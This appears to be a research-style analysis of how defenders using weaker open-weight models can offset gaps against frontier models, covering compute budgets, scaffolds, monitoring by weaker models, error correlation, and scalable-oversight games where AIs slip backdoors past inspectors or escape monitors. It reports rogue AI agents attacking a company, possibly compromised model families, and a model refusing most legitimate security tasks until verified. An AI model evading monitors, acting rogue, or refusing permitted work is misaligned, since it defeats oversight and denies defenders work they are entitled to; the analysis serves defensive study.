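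Larger budgets also seem to help less with defensive work. Kassianik and colleagues gave models a public training exercise in which they searched a company's security records to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per attempt raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. On the hacking challenges, raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 had increased its score from 76% to 86%.

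According to the researchers, extra money often paid for more searches after the model had already missed the key clue. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 94% with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek V4 Flash made 4,450 at the lower limit. Despite its cheap tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about three times as much as Opus for each point it earned.

The exercise dates from 2017, and Opus earned half the points without seeing any of the records, so it had probably seen some of the answers in training. That makes comparisons between models doubtful, though it matters less when comparing one model on two budgets. A message limit also stopped 14 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 93 attempts at the higher budget, which may have hidden part of the benefit of the larger budget. Still, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 87% on the lower budget, so switching to a better open model would have helped this defender far more than doubling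 the budget.

Extra tokens may also do little to help models repair flaws. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. The test covers ordinary bugs, and extra tokens could have a different effect on security repairs.

### The attacker can spend more too

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) predicts that an attacker's main limit will soon be how many tokens it can process over time, rather than how many hackers it employs. In Heelan's experiments, AI agents built more than 40 different attacks across six scenarios, and GPT-5.2 solved all six.

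If both sides spend more, the gap can grow. Z.ai's model card reports how many of the 869 ExploitGym tasks models completed in two hours and in six hours.

| Model | Two hours | Six hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 | 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 247 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 216 | 293 | 77 |

Increasing the time from two hours to six widened Fable 5's lead over GLM-5.3 from 76 tasks to 117. GLM-5.3 completed fewer tasks in six hours than Fable 5 did in two. Z.ai describes its set-up only for GLM-5.3 and two other Chinese models, so the closed models may have run under different conditions. But extra time would plausibly help a stronger model more, because it has some chance of finishing more of the tasks.

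A defender with a weaker model therefore has to use more computing power than the attacker, and even that may not be enough. Vermeer suggests this may be realistic against a rogue AI that has to steal its computing power piece by piece. It is less realistic against one that still runs on its developer's computing power, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

### Better scaffolds

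A scaffold can do some of the work that a weaker model does badly, such as keeping track of a long plan or checking results. The most encouraging evidence is Vincenzo Iozzo's finding that a good scaffold closed most of the bug-finding gap between open-weight models and Anthropic's Opus.

A scaffold can also improve results more than repeated attempts do, for less money. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes a system that uses game theory to work out promising moves in an attack and gives the model a summary. This guidance raised the same model's success rate on hacking exercises from 13.3% to 42.9%. Without the guidance, a defender would need four independent attempts to match that rate. The cost per success fell from $2.71 to $0.12, partly because each attempt became about seven times cheaper. The result comes from one model on attack exercises, so it is uncertain how well the method would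 work for defence.

In investigations, a large part of the problem is that models leave out evidence they have already found. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed intrusions from published reports and mixed the traces into logs of normal activity, so that less than 0.07% of the records belonged to the attack. A model received three leads, only one of them genuine, and had to work out what the attacker did and cite the records that proved it.

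With all the logs available, GPT-6 Astra retrieved enough evidence to prove 80% of the attacker's provable actions, and the open-weight MiniMax-M3 retrieved enough for 59%. Standard searches on the three leads would have found enough for only 16%. Across eleven models and seven levels of logging, the models retrieved enough evidence for an average of 44% of provable actions, but their final reports cited enough for only 25%.

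A scaffold that compares the draft report with everything the model has retrieved could recover some of those missing 19 points without a better model. It wouldn't help with the other 56% of actions, for which the models never retrieved enough evidence. Changing the scaffold can also exchange one weakness for another. When Wang and colleagues ran MiniMax-M3 in several scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex retrieved more evidence than a simple reference scaffold, but the simple one produced better-supported reports.

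Attackers can use scaffolds too, and the strongest models need less help, since they could build or repair their own tools on Zero Energy. But a defender knows its own network. It can prepare a scaffold with a list of every machine, the normal pattern of logins and the location of each log, while an intruder has to discover all this during the attack.

### Further training

Training can improve a model much more than a larger budget does. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and that both use the same base model. All the gains came from post-training, in which a developer teaches an existing model to do particular kinds of work.

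On ExploitBench, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Claude Fable 5. On the 400-point scale, this cut the gap to Fable 5 from about 415 points to 190. On ExploitGym (see the table above), GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours, while GLM-5.2 completed 39 in six.

The newer model can also be cheaper to use. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 31.4% on Z.ai's private coding test with about 50,000 output tokens per task, while GLM-5.2 scored 23.4% with 96,000. The two models are the same size, so a defender who already owns the hardware for one can run the other without buying more.

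But the improvement was uneven. GLM-5.3 did no better than GLM-5.2 on Semgrep's test of how well models find missing access checks. Z.ai says the model's hacking ability grew faster than it expected, so even a developer can't choose exactly which skills training will improve.

A defender could train an open model on its own work, but the defender would need many realistic tasks, an automatic way to grade the model's attempts and enough computing power. Few organisations have all of these. Most will have to wait for developers like Z.ai to release better models, and attackers can download those models on the same day.

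### Which shortfalls money can buy back

The prospects are best for work that a defender can repeat safely and check automatically.

| Defensive job | Can spending make up for a weaker model? |
|---|---|
| Reproducing a flaw that someone has described | Mostly, because a crash confirms success and failed attempts do no harm |
| Searching a program for unknown flaws | Partly, because more attempts find more of the flaws within the model's reach but none beyond it |
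| Investigating a past attack | Partly, through a better scaffold more than a larger budget |
| Repairing flaws | Probably not much through larger budgets |
| Testing a network with a long simulated attack | Only if the model sometimes completes the attack |
| Responding to an attack in progress | Rarely, because there may be no time or safe way to try again |

Defenders can make up some shortfalls by getting the developer's permission instead of spending more money. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9% of Kassianik and colleagues' hacking challenges because it refused most of them. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model solved 87%, although other changes to the service may have contributed.

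A defender can find out in advance which kind of shortfall it has by testing the weaker model on the defender's past incidents and known flaws, with several attempts at each of several computing budgets. If the success rate keeps rising as the budget grows, more computing is worth buying. If the model fails at the same point every time, the defender should try a different scaffold or a newer model before paying for more attempts.

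## When a weaker but different defender is worth having

A defender who knows how often two models fail still has to decide whether to rely on the stronger one, the weaker one or both, and that depends on how likely it is that the stronger model can't be trusted. The calculation below shows how high that probability must be before the weaker model is the better choice. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the probability and a real defence faces more than one kind of attack.

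### Replacing the strongest model

Let s be the share of attacks that the strongest model misses while it is sound, and w the share that the weaker model misses. Let q be the chance that the strongest model's whole family is compromised, in which case it catches nothing. On average, the strongest model then misses this share of attacks:

(1 − q) × s + q

Replacing it pays only if w is smaller than that, which is true when

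q > (w − s) / (1 − s)

If the strongest model misses 10% of attacks and the weaker one misses 30%, the break-even value of q is 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. Halving the weaker model's miss rate to 15% lowers the break-even value to 0.05/0.9, or just under 6%, which is a quarter of the earlier value.

The break-even value also equals one minus the ratio of the two models' success rates, which makes it easy to apply to test results.

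| Task | Stronger model | Weaker model | Replacement pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating attacks (Graphistry) | Claude Opus, 59% | GLM-5.2, 47% | 20% |
| Solving difficult hacking puzzles (CAISI) | Claude Mythos Preview, 65.6% | GLM-5.2, 39.3% | 40% |
| Finding missing access checks (Semgrep) | Claude Opus 5, 58.8% | Kimi K3, 24.4% | 59% |
| Finding missing access checks (Semgrep) | Claude Opus 5, 58.8% | GLM-5.2, 16.0% | 73% |

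Few defenders would put the chance that the best model is compromised as high as 73%, so replacing it for searches of this kind rarely makes sense. For investigations the threshold is 20%, which is a high estimate but not an unreasonable one. If the stronger model also refuses a third of the requests, the open model completes more of the work, so the defender should switch even if q is zero.

A defender's estimate of q should also change with events. Suppose a defender relies on the strongest model because it puts q at 5% in ordinary times, well below the 22% break-even. Then a rogue AI of unknown origin attacks. If such an attack is ten times as likely when the strongest model's family is compromised, q rises to 0.5/1.45, or about 34%. The defender should now replace the strongest model, at least until somebody identifies the attacker. Hugging Face didn't learn whose agents it had cut off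 until a week later.

The formula assumes that a compromised model catches nothing. If it still caught half of all attacks, the break-even value would rise from 22% to 50%. In jobs where the model has power to act, a compromised model could do more harm than missing every attack. If it did twice as much, for example by writing new flaws into its repairs, the break-even value would fall to about 11%. A defender could therefore reasonably use the strongest model to search logs and a weaker one to hold the passwords.

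### Adding a second model

Most defenders can run both models and act on an alarm from either. In this example, q is 10% and the miss rates remain 10% and 30%. The example also assumes the worst case for diversity, in which the weaker model catches nothing that a sound strongest model would miss.

| Defence | Missed if the strongest model is sound | Missed if it is compromised | Average missed |
|---|---|---|---|
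| Strongest alone | 10% | 100% | 19% |
| Weaker alone | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 10% | 30% | 12% |

Adding the weaker model cuts the average from 19% to 12%. The seven-point improvement is q × (1 − w), the chance that the strongest model is compromised multiplied by the weaker model's success rate.

The second model's average benefit of seven points is unevenly distributed. With 90% probability it stops nothing extra, and with 10% probability it stops 70 attacks out of 100 that would otherwise all succeed. Like insurance, it should be worth more than its average benefit to a hospital that could survive ten intrusions but not a hundred. A company that would lose about the same amount from each intrusion should value it at no more than the average.

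In practice the weaker model will catch some attacks that a sound strongest model misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers fail together:

share both miss = s × w + ρ × √(s(1 − s)) × √(w(1 − w))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two models' errors. With miss rates of 10% and 30%, ρ can't exceed about 0.51, which it reaches when the weaker model misses everything the strongest one does.

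| Correlation of errors | Both miss if the strongest model is sound | Average missed, at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.26 | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| 0.36 | 7.9% | 10.2% |
| 0.51 | 10.0% | 12.0% |

The middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured when testing how well 15 open-weight models could tell true claims from false ones. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the defender's example, that difference amounts to just over one percentage point.

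Even this small gain was unreliable in the experiments. With that method, pairs from different families both accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a defender can gain much more by testing particular pairs than by simply choosing models from different families. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, also found that a monitor's skill mattered more than its lineage for detecting planted flaws.

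These experiments measured ordinary mistakes. They didn't test whether a defender from a different model family protects against a hidden defect in the strongest model, which accounts for most of the seven points.

A defender who adds a third, fourth and fifth model gets less each time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation of their errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is

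k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

which gives about 2.2 for these nine. At that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight models, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

The rule for combining the answers matters as much as the number of models. On one set of questions, Kohli's nine models were right 72.0% of the time by majority vote, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second set, the vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best model 84.2%. But all nine models were wrong on only 5.1% of the first set, so the majority often outvoted a model that had the right answer. A defender who acts on any single alarm would keep those right answers, but would also act on every false alarm from any of the nine.

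### What the second model costs

The running cost of a second model is the easiest cost to estimate. A second model at the same price doubles the bill, and one at half the price adds 50%. A defender can reduce the added cost by using the second model only on the most important systems, but the other systems then don't get its protection.

False alarms can cost far more. Suppose a company records 10,000 harmless events a day, and the strongest model wrongly flags 1% of them and the weaker model 2%. The strongest model alone raises 100 false alarms a day, and the two together raise 200 to 300, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. If each takes half an hour to dismiss, as OpenAI's rule for its own monitor allows, the second model adds 50 to 100 hours of work a day, which would take six to twelve extra full-time responders.

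If the company doesn't hire more staff, the existing staff will start to miss genuine alarms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists alert fatigue, time pressure and excessive trust in automation among the predictable ways human oversight fails. In the example above, the strongest model alone catches 81% of attacks on average and the pair catches 88%. If the extra alarms made responders overlook 8% of the genuine ones, the pair would stop about as many attacks as the strongest model alone.

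Checking also slows decisions down. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), AI supervisors watched recordings of AI agents doing office work for an imaginary online shop. A supervisor had to approve or replace each action that couldn't be undone, such as a refund. The average job needed 17 of these checks, each a separate request to the supervising model. This delay may be acceptable for refunds, but a responder who needs to isolate a machine within minutes may not be able to wait for a check.

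A sensible compromise is to require both models' approval only for actions that are hard to reverse and can safely wait. For urgent containment, the defender could let either model act alone but limit it to actions such as disconnecting a single machine for an hour.

### When the weaker model fails too

So far the weaker model has missed 30% of attacks whether or not the strongest one is compromised. But the weaker model may have the same flaw as the strongest one, especially if its developer trained it on the stronger model's outputs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* suggests that even a different architecture may do little to make models' errors more varied. The attacker may also be much stronger than the weaker model and adapt to it, in which case a miss rate measured on past attacks is too low.

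Both problems raise the weaker model's miss rate in exactly the situation for which the defender bought it. Call this higher rate w*. Replacing the strongest model then pays only if

q > (w − s) / ((w − s) + (1 − w*))

| What happens to the weaker model when the strongest is compromised | w* | Replacement pays if q exceeds | Missed by both together, at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works as well as usual | 30% | 22% | 12% |
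| It misses twice as many attacks | 60% | 33% | 15% |
| It has a 50% chance of sharing the flaw | 65% | 36% | 15.5% |
| It misses nearly everything | 90% | 67% | 18% |
| It misses everything | 100% | Never | 19% |

The benefit of adding the weaker model shrinks from seven points to one as w* rises to 90%. At that level, the harm from false alarms would probably outweigh the benefit. Whether to add the weaker model therefore depends heavily on how quickly its checks fail as its opponent gets stronger.

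### How oversight fails as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure this. Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The researchers had up to 14 models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other, the guard, tries to stop it.

| Game | The guard's job | What happens as models become more capable | Guard's estimated success rate at a 400-point gap |
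|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out which player is secretly their enemy | Guards improve faster than their opponents | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a hidden harmful change in a program | Attackers improve faster than guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guards improve, attackers hardly do | 9.4% |

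Each model got two Elo ratings per game, one for playing the guard and one for playing the opponent. As on CAISI's scale, a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. To see how skill at each game depends on general ability, Engels and colleagues plotted these ratings against the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. They fitted a line that is straight in the middle and can level off at either end, because a model may be too weak to play at all or so strong that more general ability doesn't help.

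The success rates in the last column are discouraging. Even the 51.7% for Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. If an attack on a real network resembled the other three games, w* would be around 90% and a second model would add almost nothing.

A chain of models, in which a trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, doesn't avoid the problem, because these rates already assume the best possible number of steps. Every check in the chain has to succeed. Suppose the gap is 400 points, each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and guards and attackers of equal ability are evenly matched. A single check then succeeds 9% of the time. Two checks across 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so the chain succeeds only 6% of the time, which is worse than the single check.

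If the job favours the guard by 400 points, perhaps because the guard can see everything the attacker does, a single check succeeds 50% of the time. Two smaller checks each succeed 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. A chain of weaker models is therefore useful only when the job already favours the guard.

These figures may not apply directly to a defender in December 2026. Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. The 400-point gap is also an extrapolation, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from the tiny Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o. The gap between today's best open-weight model and the frontier is probably much smaller than 400 points on that scale. CAISI's 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is on a different scale, whose points come from success at tasks,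 not from people's votes.

The games were also artificial. Engels and colleagues told the models to misbehave, and they note that many of the hidden changes would be obvious to a person. The Backdoor Code results are more encouraging for weaker guards. Stronger attackers won more often because they produced more working changes, but their working changes were no more likely to get past the inspector than those of weaker attackers.

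### Later evidence

In later experiments, a model's general strength often had little to do with how well it supervised others. In Canale and Soulis' test, five models supervised 87 jobs. The test included 25 jobs that would have succeeded without help, so that needless interventions counted against a supervisor. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, did about as well as any other. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining a failure afterwards but the worst at preventing one. However, the supervised agents were small models making honest mistakes, so the test didn't include a strong opponent.

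*The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports how well nine models detected a simple mismatch that a 20-line program could find every time. The models averaged 60.9%, not far above chance, and the best reached 70%. Their scores had no clear link with general ability, although nine models are too few to rule out a modest one. Telling the models what to compare closed more than half of the gap between them and the program. A defender with a weaker model should therefore try clearer instructions, or a short program, before paying for a stronger model.

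Reading a stronger model's reasoning may help a weaker defender less than hoped. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models part of a stronger model's written reasoning and measured how often they could then finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12 stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for how useful its reasoning was. More accurate models generally wrote less useful reasoning, but the link was weak. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so developers may be able to build models that are accurate and also write useful reasoning.

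A weaker model can also respond badly to a correct warning. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bargain over a used car with a hidden fault. A small monitoring model warned the buyer whenever it judged that the seller was concealing something. The warnings made buyers walk away more often, but the less capable buyers often accepted a bad deal anyway. In a network attack, a second model could similarly raise the alarm correctly and then choose the wrong response. A defender can avoid this by letting the weaker model raise alarms and leaving the response to people or fixed rules.

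### The case for and against weaker checks

Eric Drexler argues for relying on many different systems, none of which a defender has to trust completely. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he suggests having some models compete to propose plans while others look for faults in them, with people choosing between the plans. Specialised agents would then carry out small parts of the work, and other systems would check the results. Drexler thinks deception becomes much harder if it fails whenever a single participant speaks up.

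The arithmetic supports Drexler if the checks are independent. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 70% chance of missing a harmful plan or staying silent about it. If their failures are independent, the plan gets past all five 17% of the time. But if the five are only as effective as two independent reviewers, as Kohli's correlation would suggest, it gets past them 49% of the time.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* reports a more recent argument that perfect alignment of AI with human wishes is mathematically impossible, so people should aim for a varied population of AI systems that correct one another. The researchers also show that AI agents can influence each other without central control, but this doesn't show that weak agents can restrain strong ones.

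Drexler's argument is similarly limited, because it is mainly about systems that differ from one another and applies even if all of them are extremely capable. If it is right, a defender needn't fear that every model will join a conspiracy, but an honest reviewer still won't expose a plan it can't understand.

Critics of weaker checks rely on both this second problem and the risk of collusion. They argue that a sufficiently capable attacker will find methods that a much weaker defender can't recognise, and that adding more weak defenders won't help because they will all fail. In the formula, w* then reaches 100% and the benefit of a second model falls to zero. The critics are right when the weaker model has to understand the attacker's plan to stop it, such as when it must judge whether a strange sequence of logins is an attack or ordinary maintenance.

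The critics' argument doesn't apply when checking is much easier than doing. A crash proves that a flaw exists, no matter how capable the model that found it. A proof checker can verify a long mathematical argument that it could never have produced. A rule that no program may copy a database works even if the defender doesn't know why an attacker wants the data, as long as the attacker can't get around the rule. The gap in ability hardly matters for these jobs, because the defender can use the strongest model to generate ideas and a simple, independent check to make the decision.

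Weaker models can also restrain a stronger one when there is a safe default. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) let a stronger model choose between actions, with doing nothing or deferring to someone else as the default. Several weaker overseers scored each action, and the system penalized an action more the further its scores were from the default's. After each decision, the system increased the penalties if harm had occurred and relaxed them if it hadn't. On a modified test of software repair, the weaker overseers restrained a stronger model that was deliberately working against them.

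The overseers didn't need to understand the stronger model's plan, only to notice that an action was unusual. Overman and Bayati also prove that the long-run rate of harm stays close to a limit the user sets. But the proof requires the system to find out whether each action did harm. If a rogue AI concealed the damage, the system would count the AI's actions as safe and relax the penalties.

A safe default is also easier to find when repairing software than when defending a network under attack. A company can leave a suspicious repair uninstalled for a day while people examine it. During an intrusion, doing nothing may let the attacker succeed, so the defender has to act on the judgement of whichever model it still trusts.

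## Whether the gap is closing

Open-weight models gained on closed ones until about January 2025. Evaluators disagree about whether the lag has kept shrinking since then.

### Before 2025

Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first open model to approach the frontier, but it wasn't very close. On four tests from that period, with scores scaled so that the best result on each was 100, Llama 2 70B averaged 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7.

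A year later, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B became the first open model to roughly match GPT-4, which had come out 16 months earlier. Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind. Both figures can be right, because Llama also went past GPT-4, and Raschka counts from when a closed model first reached Llama's own score. That was in May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o.

One release can change the lag by months. DeepSeek V3 appeared in late December 2024, and yaroslavvb puts it almost ten months behind, the widest gap on record by that measure. DeepSeek-R1 followed less than four weeks later and was 130 days behind on Raschka's scale. The UK AI Security Institute found that the gap had been narrowing for a year and a half up to January 2025. Whether it then narrowed or widened depended on which tests the institute used.

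### The measurements in order

| Date | Measurement | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, general ability at release | 71 days | Raschka |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, general ability at release | 130 days | Raschka |
| January to September 2025 | Cyber tests of open models | 6–10 months | AISI |
| October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
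| May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber tests of open models | 4–7 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, general ability at release | 95 days | Raschka |
| October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months | Barry |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability at release | 64 days | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on new cyber ranges | About 4–5 months | UK AISI |

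Figures in the table are comparable only if they come from the same evaluator. The figures for Raschka's four releases were, in order, 71, 130, 95 and 64 days, which isn't much of a trend.

Mantell and Stewart describe the change in Epoch AI's estimate of the gap, from three months to four, as a slight widening. But the three-month figure is an average over almost three years, so it doesn't show how the gap changed during that time. In index points, the gap went from 7 to 8, which could easily be chance, since the 90% confidence interval for the later figure runs from 7 to 11.

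AISI's results are the best evidence that the gap is narrowing. The institute kept a fixed set of short tasks to compare models from different years, and the lag on its tests fell by two to three months. In July, AISI warned that this reduction did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5, so open models did make comparable gains, after about the usual delay. Barry's figure of 6–7 months comes from a different index and doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

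Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 arrived ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink. But Kimi K3 never completed an attack on ExploitBench, so Amodei's estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities held up better than those benchmarks suggested.

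In the comparison across 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around DeepSeek-R1's release and then grew on both private and public tests.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed how much the choice of test matters. The lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and Dborin used a straight-line fit to project that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. He didn't believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

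### Fewer months, but as many releases

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that the gap is closing. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. By their account, this time has halved with each era. The last two columns of the table below compare it with how often the leading developers released new models.

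| Era | Closed model | Open model that caught up | Months taken | Average days between frontier releases | Catch-up time in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 | 213 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 51 | 2.9 |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. There are only three data points, and the result depends on the choice of starting model. If the agentic era began with GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, the last catch-up took six months instead of 4.8.

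Open models have hardly gained ground when the gap is measured in releases. They were two to three releases behind in 2024 and are about three behind now. This suggests that much of the halving comes from the whole industry moving faster. It doesn't prove that the gap in ability has stayed the same, because more frequent releases probably bring smaller improvements.

The same problem affects AISI's cyber results. The midpoint of its range for the lag fell from eight months to five and a half. In late 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months, so an eight-month lag meant that the frontier model could handle tasks twice as long as open models could. AISI later estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, at which a lag of five and a half months means tasks 2.3 times as long. On these estimates, the gap in ability grew slightly even though the lag shrank by almost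 a third. But if the faster doubling had already begun by early 2025, the factor fell from 3.3 to 2.3, which would be real progress for open models. AISI's data aren't enough to determine when the acceleration began.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026) that the gap was "holding steady" at about six months, and he expected it to stay between six and nine. The evidence since then fits a steady gap better than a closing one, although his range looks a little high for general ability.

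### What lets open developers keep up

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It is surprising that MiniMax and Z.ai keep up at all, and something must be making up for the difference in spending.

Developers behind the frontier catch up partly by copying methods. After OpenAI showed with o1 that training a model to reason at length worked, several developers did the same within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much computing to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Chinese developers also publish methods that their competitors build on. Lambert thinks this spreads good ideas faster than in Silicon Valley, where researchers swap secrets privately.

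Copying has a minimum delay, because a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still have to train a model, which Epoch AI estimates would take perhaps three months. Doing more post-training on an existing base model can be quicker. Z.ai needed only two months for GLM-5.3, and Moonshot needed about three for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Axios reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

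Competition shortens the wait between releases. Suppose each new open model is three months behind the frontier when it comes out. If one developer releases a model every six months, the best open model is three months behind at first and nine months behind just before its replacement, or six on average. If three equally good developers each keep that schedule but stagger their releases evenly, a new model arrives every two months and the average falls to four. A defender therefore benefits from having several open developers even if none of them gets any better.

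### How much comes from distillation

The most disputed cause is distillation from stronger models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected as much as 100 billion tokens of Claude's output, while about 4 billion tokens are enough to teach a smaller model much of what DeepSeek-R1 can do.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the saving was a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test, but only several-fold on graduate-level science questions. This difference suggests that the mathematics result is a poor guide to general ability. The open model Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth as much training data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it could have contributed at most a factor of six.

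Size also limits how much a model can learn. On a set of contest mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the computing power needed for training several-fold, but not tenfold. If the reduction is three- to sixfold, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power shrinks to between 1.7-fold and 3.3-fold. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods can close the remaining gap, because the leading developers can copy from open models too.

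*America’s Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, gives distillation a larger role. It argues that distillation shortens the most expensive stretch, between a strong base model and one near the frontier. In its view, distillation explains much of the Chinese lead over American open models, even if it accounts for a smaller share of what the Chinese models can do. Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because models now learn mainly by attempting tasks themselves. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he calls it "not a panacea" and predicts that restricting it would not decide how far behind open models are.

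GLM-5.3 gives Lambert's view some support. Restricted access to Mythos Preview and strict safeguards on Claude Fable 5 made it inconvenient to distill hacking skills from either, yet by August Z.ai had a model that could build complete attacks. That model could still have learned general programming and planning from closed models. A better test would be for closed developers to block distillation effectively for several months. If open models then fell further behind with the next one or two releases, Sequoia would be right.

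The answer also affects whether the weaker model is worth having. Suppose distillation raises the share of attacks that an open model catches from 70% to 80%, but might also pass on the flaw that makes the strongest model untrustworthy, in which case the distilled model catches none. If the strongest model is compromised and the chance of inheriting its flaw is above one in eight, the distilled model catches fewer attacks on average than the undistilled one, because seven-eighths of 80% is 70%. A defender can easily measure the ten-point improvement, but nobody knows how to measure the chance of inheriting an undiscovered flaw.

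### What could widen the gap

Limited computing power is the most obvious threat to open developers. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

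Yet people have long expected computing power to widen the gap, and in mid-2026 Lambert was surprised that it hadn't. He now expects money and customers to matter more. Developers increasingly train models on the kind of work people do with AI agents, and the companies with the most users see the most of it. He also predicted that Chinese open developers could struggle to raise funds from late 2026, and that the effect on their models would show up three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro's good results in December came too early to count against that prediction.

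AI could also speed up research at the companies with the best models. In April, Epoch AI described this effect as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. But even a modest advantage would add up. If the leading developers progressed 25% faster than today while open developers kept their current pace, a gap worth six months of progress at today's rate would grow to nine months within a year.

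Release dates understate the gap because developers have their models before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Open models matched GPT-4 16 months after its release, which was more than 23 months after OpenAI finished training it. Cloutier and colleagues also assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable. If companies hold models back for longer, open developers will also have fewer strong models to learn from.

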